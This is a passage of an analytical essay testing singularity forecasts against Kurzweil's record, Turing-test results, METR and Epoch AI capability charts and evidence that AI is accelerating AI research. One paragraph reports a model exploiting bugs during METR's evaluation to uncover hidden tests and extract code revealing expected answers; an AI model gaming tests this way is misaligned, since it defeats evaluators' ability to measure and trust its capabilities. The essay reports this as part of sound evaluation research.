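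The lowest score for Kurzweil, 7 per cent, comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed well-known futurists' records in "Futurist prediction methods and accuracy" (2022). Luu chose and graded the predictions himself, so his figure reflects one person's judgement, as Kurzweil's own figure does.

| Scorer | Predictions scored | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
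| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | his own selection | 7% |

Kurzweil's 86 per cent and the volunteers' 42 per cent concern the same chapter, so the gap must come from the scoring. The way the text was divided explains only a little of it. Armstrong had 172 claims and Kurzweil had 147, and 42 per cent of 172 is about 72. Even if the 25 extra claims were all false and were left out, the volunteers' figure would rise only to 72 out of 147, or 49 per cent. Hostility is also unlikely to explain the gap, since LessWrong's readers tended to take forecasts of powerful AI more seriously than most people did.

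Most of the gap probably comes from how generously the scorers read each claim. Kurzweil predicted in the book that computer memories with a rotating disk, such as hard drives and DVDs, would be "on their way out". In 2009 phones, music players and a few laptops used memory chips, but nearly every desktop computer still had a hard drive. Kurzweil could fairly call the prediction correct, while a volunteer who looked at what was in the shops could fairly call it wrong. He also predicted that most purchases of books, albums, videos and games would involve no physical object. That was shrewd for 1999, but in 2009 people were still buying mostly printed books and DVDs.

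An author grading his own predictions also knows what he meant, and tends to remember the version that came true. This is a reason to prefer the volunteers' score for 2009. But neither score comes with a baseline, such as how many of the same claims an ordinary engineer would have got right in 1999, so it is hard to say whether 42 per cent is impressive.

The fall from 42 to 24 per cent is easier to interpret because Armstrong used much the same method both times. *Halfway to the Singularity* also reports that many of the 2009 predictions that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020. Kurzweil was often right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. A forecaster who consistently overestimates the speed of change will do worse the further ahead he looks, which also fits the record of the computing curve.

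Some predictions failed for reasons other than slow hardware. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that most text would be dictated by 2009. Speech recognition became cheap and accurate in the following decade, but people kept typing, partly because dictating an email in an office is awkward. A price curve can help predict when a product becomes possible, but it is little help in predicting whether people will want to use it.

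Being right but late is a more serious failure for a singularity forecast than for other predictions. Kurzweil's forecast was distinctive because of its dates, since few of his critics deny that machines might one day become very powerful, and almost any plausible technology will arrive eventually.

### The Turing test and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 has held up best, though it was the one that sounded boldest to many people in 2005. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass by then. Each staked $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and a lifetime of experience, which a machine could not pick up from text.

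Because "the Turing test" can mean many things, the two men agreed on detailed rules. Three judges each hold two-hour text interviews with four candidates, one computer and three people. Each judge then decides which candidates are human and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is a person. Its median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

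Machines have since passed a much shorter test. In "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported on about a thousand conversations. Each judge spent five minutes messaging a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. The team told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew Internet culture and used slang.

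| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

A machine that judges could not tell from a person would score 50 per cent. GPT-4.5, when playing a character, scored higher, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. This meets Alan Turing's less demanding 1950 forecast that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

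This result is a long way from meeting the terms of the bet. Each judge had five minutes to split between two conversations, enough for only a handful of questions. ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, still won almost a quarter of the time, so many of the judges can't have been very demanding. The large effect of the character also suggests that style mattered more to them than knowledge or reasoning. Over two hours, a judge could teach the candidate a new game, return to an earlier remark or look for contradictions in its life story.

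The length of the test does seem to matter. In "The Imitation Game According To Turing" (2025), Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo with no time limit, and all but one participant identified the machine. The result shows that a five-minute test cannot substitute for a two-hour one, but the study was small and used an older model than GPT-4.5, so the best systems of 2026 might still pass.

The bet runs until the end of 2029, and Kurzweil's chances look far better than when he made it. The models that Jones and Bergen tested are already well behind the best ones. Part of the remaining problem is practical. Companies train their assistants to say that they are AI, and answering instantly on every subject reveals that a machine is not human. Somebody would have to build or instruct a system to be slow, forgetful and consistent about an invented life, and then organise 24 hours of interviews.

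A win would still be weak evidence that computing had kept to Kurzweil's curve. He did not expect hardware alone to be enough. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked*, he predicted brain-level hardware for a thousand dollars in 2020 and the software around 2030. As AI Impacts reconstructs his argument, the software was to come from reverse-engineering the brain, helped by scanners whose resolution doubled every year. The models that passed the five-minute test instead learned from enormous amounts of text, and they ran in data centres on hardware costing far more than a thousand dollars. If a machine wins the bet in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date even though the cheap hardware was late and the software was developed differently than he expected.

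## Do measures of AI capability show a runaway?

Computers have fallen behind Kurzweil's price curve, but the AI models that run on them have improved faster than many specialists expected. Forecasts of an AI singularity now often start from either a chart of the length of tasks that models can complete or one that combines their scores on many tests. Both charts show very fast progress, which sped up around 2024. A runaway would require more than one speed-up, because each round of improvement would have to make the next one come sooner.

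### How METR measures the length of a task

The chart of task lengths comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

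METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of software tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model tries each task six times. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-curve to the model's success rate. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This figure doesn't show how much results can vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

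The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project might finish much sooner.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) recalculated the trend that January after enlarging the set from 170 tasks to 228:

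| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(For models before 2023, the last column reuses the original estimates.) The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later estimated the doubling time at about four months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. A year later, the horizon would be about 18 hours if it doubled every seven months, 40 hours if it doubled every four months and 86 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

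The doubling time gets shorter with each row of the table. Faster-than-exponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single speedup around 2024. METR tested a hyperbola on the models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. METR doesn't use a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown.

Newer models have not changed the long-run trend much. A chart by Poleg, using METR's results for models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. A few extra months of data can't change a long trend much, so this is only weak evidence against a continuing speed-up. But METR's earlier change of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days, a much larger change than the newer models made.

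### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

If the doubling time is still shrinking, the newest models should show it, but their time horizons are the hardest to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95 per cent range for METR's estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, Opus 4.6 would be hardly better than Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, while at the high end the horizon would have been doubling about every three weeks.

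In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent. The estimated horizon then depends on a handful of very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

Cheating can also make a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs to uncover hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

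A model's time horizon can become infinite without a runaway. If its success rate stayed above 50 per cent however long the task, its horizon on METR's measure would have no upper limit, even though the model might be only slightly better than the one before.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.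 Both skills matter for a runaway, since a system that improves itself has to choose which ideas are worth trying.

### An index that rises in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, avoids relying on one set of tasks. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best explain all the scores through the formula

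expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

The best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, and has since risen by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166, a gain of about 15 points a year since GPT-5. The ranking of models depends partly on which tests count. GPT-6 Astra leads overall and in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher on software engineering.

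One speed-up followed by more than two years at a steady pace does not look like a runaway. But progress that is linear on Epoch AI's index can be exponential on METR's time-horizon scale. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, a rise of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At that rate, fifteen points a year would be three doublings, or one every four months.

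It can also look like an S-curve. The next table shows an imaginary series of models that gains 15 points a year. The time horizon doubles with every five points gained, and a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 | 7.5 minutes | 1.5% |
| 1 | 130 | 1 hour | 11% |
| 2 | 145 | 8 hours | 50% |
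| 3 | 160 | 64 hours | 89% |
| 4 | 175 | 512 hours | 98.5% |

Progress looks steady in the second column and explosive in the third, while in the last AI appears to be approaching a ceiling. This is an example of Walsh's objection about scales. Even the claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on a point at 160 being worth as much as a point at 130.

The growth rate also depends on which ability is measured. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models answer questions without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer half the time has doubled only about once a year since 2019.

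OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. METR's time horizon had already grown about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Mowshowitz attributes this earlier progress to later stages of training, which perplexity leaves out. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change in perplexity is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used little test data.

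### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In 2016 Walsh argued that better speech and image recognition had not improved deep learning itself, because every advance in the method had come from human effort. There is now fairly good evidence that AI helps improve the method. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

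The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The result depends on which models are included and how the line is drawn. The table uses METR's assessment, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and a chart refitted by LessWrong user dprkay in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026).

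| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| dprkay's fit, with a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.63 times after the jump |
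| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row helps explain why the public index shows no new speed-up while Anthropic's does. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would raise its growth rate without moving the frontier. METR offers two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos followed by the old pace. He thinks the unreleased models, which outsiders can't check, rule this out.

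Even if the speed-up is real, AI need not be its cause. METR is confident that Anthropic was not scaling up its training runs faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thinks other causes were important when the acceleration began in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. These findings can both be partly right, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without scaling up its training runs faster.

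Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

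#### From faster researchers to faster progress

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research AI had automated. By its count, Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The index measures the share of work done by AI, not the speed of research, and that share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

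Anthropic was more cautious about speed. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company said in a public document in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

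Staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. The two figures are still compatible. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast, because the rest would take as long as before.

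Counting code doesn't solve this problem. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to estimate how much Anthropic's research has sped up from the increase in its code output. A commenter discussing his estimate wrote that their team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

A doubled pace becomes a runaway only if the pace keeps increasing. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year. If the pace doubled after every further 29 points, the next 29 would take a year, the following 29 six months and the 29 after that three months, so all later progress would fit within two years. The milestone schedules got their accumulation dates from the same arithmetic. If the pace instead stayed at its new level, the index would again rise in a straight line, but more steeply than before. A single doubling is consistent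 with both outcomes. The pace could also fall back if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

#### Naam's case from real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the models manage tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

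Part of the gap comes from METR's use of newcomers to time its tasks, since an expert might be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained, which Naam attributes to benchmarks that favour tidy problems with answers a computer can check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports him. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two that top its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

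A low starting level would not prevent a runaway. As Naam acknowledges, even a hundredfold gap would close in about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. His evidence on growth therefore matters more. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, better benchmark scores are not producing equally fast gains in research. But four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Researchers who trust a model more will give it harder work, which can hold down its success rate even as it improves.

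### Why these charts cannot confirm the milestone curve

METR's time-horizon data can't show whether rapid progress in AI is the final stretch of the curve that runs from the origin of life to the Internet. The series goes back only to 2019, so it is shorter than any interval between two of Modis's milestones. It also can't be used to count milestones, because AI is at most one entry on his list, however long the time horizon becomes.

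METR and Epoch AI also designed their measures when it was already clear that language models were improving quickly. METR introduced the time horizon in 2025 and applied it retroactively to earlier models. People are more likely to build and publicise a chart of something that is growing fast than of something that has stalled. None of the milestone forecasts predicted how long a task AI could complete by a given year, so growth in the time horizon can't count as a success for them.

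Models released since March 2025 can test METR's trend as a forecast. Extending the seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour gives a little over three hours for February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours, and even the bottom of its range was above five. Exponential growth in this one ability has therefore held up on new data, though it was faster than forecast. This supports the claim that particular technologies improve exponentially, but not the separate claim about milestones.

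Even if the milestone curve failed, a feedback loop in AI would be no less likely, because I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on a pattern in the dates of the printing press and the transistor. Signs of such a loop are therefore worth examining separately. METR found no obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress within the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times during the visit. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

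The estimates have also been rising. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz himself thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the speed-up will feed on itself, which the evidence so far cannot establish. But some consequences would follow even without a runaway. If the pace merely stays at twice its old level, then while a safety test or a law is prepared over two years, models will advance as far as they used to in four.

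## What would a fair test of these forecasts require?

Forecasts that look decades ahead rarely get a fair test, whatever their subject. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for past collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but learned little about their accuracy because many forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong, few came with a stated probability, and hardly any allowed a comparison with a simple guess. The milestone forecasts share these faults, and the people judging them chose some of the scoring rules after seeing what had happened.

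### Rules to settle before the count

A fair test most needs a fixed definition of a milestone. One 1964 forecast in Muehlhauser's sample was for a central data store with wide access between 1971 and 1991. The Internet could count as fulfilling it in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is not open to interpretation in this way. Milestone forecasts are vaguer than either because they give a year but no event, so without a fixed definition a scorer can find something to match almost any date.

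The definition also needs a rule for combining events into one milestone, and that rule must be the same before and after 1995. Modis counted an event as "major" if it appeared at least twice in the collected lists, which would work if somebody else collected the lists. The word "singularity" also needs a careful definition, since *Making AI Inevitable* cites a count of nine overlapping theories of what it means.

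The judges should not know which dates the curves predict. Modis knew them when he decided to count AI as a milestone, and nobody can tell how much that influenced him. Even without the dates, judges in the 2020s can't avoid hearing about AI, so they should also rate older inventions that narrowly missed the list, to show how much they favour whatever is in the news.

A forecast also needs a starting date and a rule for deciding when the predicted milestone was reached. Otherwise a forecaster can restart the exponential schedule after every late milestone and never be proved wrong.

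Each predicted date needs an error range, and for the milestones a realistic range is very wide. The rough 95 per cent range for the end of Korotayev's hyperbola runs from the early 2000s to about 2070. Depending on where in that range the end falls, the first milestone after the Internet could have come anywhere from about 2000 to about 2030. That range includes AI in 2023 and comes close to the S-curve's date of 2033, so this one milestone was unlikely to show which curve fits better. Modis does calculate errors for his 2025 dates, but only from the scatter within each cluster of events. He writes that he did not try to estimate systematic errors, which would include those from putting an event in the wrong cluster or counting one that doesn't belong.

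An error range should come with a probability. As Muehlhauser points out, a forecaster who is right half the time has done badly if he claimed 90 per cent confidence and well if he claimed 50.

The wait since the last milestone is always unfinished, so a fair test should record it as "longer than" its present length. If a scorer ignores the wait until the next milestone occurs, a forecast can't be counted wrong however long nothing happens, and treating the wait as complete makes it too short. In January 2020, the wait since the Internet was longer than 25 years, which counted against forecasts of 13 and 17 years but was little evidence for or against a forecast of 38. The wait since AI is less than four years, so it provides almost no evidence yet.

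A fair test should score each curve, its rivals and a crude baseline in the same way. A forecaster can build an excellent record from easy forecasts, such as Muehlhauser's example that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. For milestones, a natural baseline is that the next interval will be as long as the last one, which requires no theory of history.

A forecaster should report every series they examined, including those that did not fit. If someone tries twenty worthless curves, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Readers who see only the curve that passed will think it impressive.

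### If five milestones were expected

The exponential curve put five milestones between 2009 and 2021, followed at once by all the rest, and Modis found none. Taken literally, the schedule has failed. A gentler test ignores the later milestones and treats five as an average. When events happen independently of one another and m of them are expected, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k:

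chance of k events = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

With m = 5, the chance of no milestones is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent. The chance of exactly one is five times as large, so the chance of at most one is about 4 per cent. Counting AI as a milestone makes the record six times as likely under the exponential. This weakens the case against the curve considerably, though 4 per cent is still low.

The calculation favors the exponential trend in two ways. AI arrived in 2023, two years after the fifth milestone was due, so a strict count for the period would still be zero. The past milestones were also spaced much more evenly than independent events would be, and if that continued, long gaps would be rarer than the Poisson formula predicts.

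Other simplifications make the exponential look worse than it should. The formula treats the expected number of milestones as known, although Modis conceded that the dates could be wrong by more than 20 years. If a better estimate is two milestones instead of five, the chance of at most one rises to 41 per cent. The formula also assumes that a delay to one milestone doesn't affect the next. If each advance helps to produce the following one, a single delay would hold up all the later milestones, so four missing milestones would count as a single failure.

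A test of the first interval alone avoids that last problem. The exponential predicted 13.4 years, and the wait for AI was 28. If the wait were completely random with an average of 13.4 years, it would last at least 28 years about 12 per cent of the time. But the older intervals were more regular, typically missing the exponential by a factor of about 1.45. If the new interval varies as much as they did, the chance of a wait that long is only about 3 per cent. All these calculations count against the exponential, but none is strong enough to rule it out without the schedule's impossible ending.

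### Scoring the first interval against a simple guess

Ratios are a fairer measure than years for intervals that run from billions of years to decades. Each score in the next table is the longer of the predicted and actual intervals divided by the shorter, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and a higher score is worse. Each row uses a date that a scorer might choose for the first milestone after the Internet.

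| Date of the milestone | Exponential (13.4 years) | Hyperbola (16.6 years) | S-curve (38 years) | Same as last interval (45 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (17 years) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 2018 (23 years) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2023 (28 years) | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

With Modis's date of 2023, the S-curve does best, followed by the baseline, which assumes that the pace does not change. Both accelerating curves do worse than the baseline, though the hyperbola does so by a very narrow margin. Dating AI's arrival to 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, would put the hyperbola ahead of the baseline.

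The S-curve beats the baseline only slightly on this row, and neither predicted a much shorter interval, so the result is poor evidence for the bell shape. A forecaster who expected intervals to shrink slowly, say from 45 years to 35, would have beaten the S-curve.

### How hindcasts test technology curves

Technology researchers can test forecasts without waiting decades by running a hindcast, in which they fit a curve to the data up to a past date and compare its forecasts with what followed, as Roodman did for world output. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas across 62 technologies, from transistors and aluminium to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage a year. Another was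 Wright's law, proposed in 1936 from the cost of aeroplanes, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the known data well but forecast new data so badly that the team dropped it from the final comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the formula had been fitted to chance variations in the past data. The same problem could affect a comparison of Modis's exponential and S-curve by their fit to the same past milestones, since the S-curve also has an extra constant to adjust.

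Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, and found that its square root rose by roughly 0.025 for every year ahead. At long range, the logarithmic error therefore grows more than proportionally with the number of years. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The central forecast falls by two-thirds over the decade, but the top of the range barely changes.

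Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, improved the method by treating cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the effects of the shock last. A bad year moves the whole future path, whereas in an ordinary trend line the technology is expected to catch up. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

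τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks accumulating. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, and it becomes the larger of the two over long horizons. With a trend estimated from five yearly changes, the squared error is ten times as large for a 20-year forecast as for a 5-year one.

The researchers checked this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew as the formula predicted, once the researchers allowed for good and bad years to come in runs. Without that allowance, the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Many of the forecasts overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests, but the researchers accounted for this by running the same procedure on simulated data. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they found some evidence that progress was slower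 than predicted.

Restarting a forecast after a milestone is missed is harmless if the old forecast stays on the record. Farmer and Lafond similarly start each forecast from the latest known cost, but they fix the rule beforehand and score every forecast, including those that later data made outdated.

Their choice of technologies is less strict. They began with 66 and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. They list all 13, and leaving them out makes sense for a study of improving technologies. But they selected using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Someone who had to pick the improving technologies in advance would probably have done worse.

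#### What the error formula implies for Kurzweil

Kurzweil gave no error range for his computing curve, but Farmer and Lafond's formula can supply a rough one. For a forecast made in 2005 from forty years of data, the 95 per cent range for 2023 would be a factor of 26 either way if computing per dollar was as erratic as the price of transistors, and a factor of about 175 if it was as erratic as the price of memory chips. By his own data, Kurzweil missed by a factor of 83, which is within the wider range, so the miss could be ordinary forecasting error. The stronger evidence against his curve is that growth slowed when he had predicted it would speed up.

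For 2045, forty years ahead, the same calculation gives a factor of 300 to 9,000 either way. At growth of 50 per cent a year, computing takes 14 to 22 years to improve that much, so a forecast of 2045 based on a steady exponential would mean some time between the 2020s and the 2060s. Even that range depends on extrapolating far beyond the 20 years covered by the main hindcasts and on the underlying trend never changing.

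The hindcasts support extending an exponential for ten or fifteen years with wide error bars. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues further that S-curves describe only short stretches of noisy exponentials. That would count against Modis's view that every exponential is the early part of a logistic curve. However, Nagy and colleagues did not include an S-curve among the six formulas they compared, and a record of 10 to 39 years may be too short to show a ceiling.

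Similar forecasts from two formulas may not be independent evidence. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. The two laws are nearly equivalent when production grows exponentially. Korotayev's hyperbola and Modis's exponential are related in the same way, so when both put a milestone around 2010, the second forecast adds little support to the first.

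### What past forecasts of AI can teach

Forecasts of AI offer a larger but less tidy sample than milestones. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that experts contradicted one another and that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. If that is right, it would mean that expertise does not help people predict when AI will arrive.

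That comparison was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Schmidhuber each appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, which Grace could find only because they had published their data.

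Armstrong then sorted the forecasters properly and counted how far ahead they had placed AI:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, so the original finding was wrong in substance too. But all except "Others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. Such a date is close enough to matter to the forecaster but far enough off that they won't soon be proved wrong. When Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, his date of 2029 for human-level AI was 24 years away. If he turns out to be right, a fair scorer would still count how many of the others who chose that distance were wrong.

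Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and Kurzweil's 1999 book. They concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. They also called for wider uncertainty in every kind of prediction. Five famous cases can't establish how often experts fail, since a prediction may be famous because it failed. The advice to prefer explicit models is also of limited use here, because the milestone curves are explicit models and have not done well.

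The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a better-controlled study of political and economic forecasts, whose questions had fixed answers and a known chance of being guessed correctly at random. Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found that accuracy declined less over longer forecasts than he had expected, though many people cite the study as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. The scores provide little evidence about a forecast for 2045, because few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due when Tetlock reported them in 2005.

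### Can so few events decide anything?

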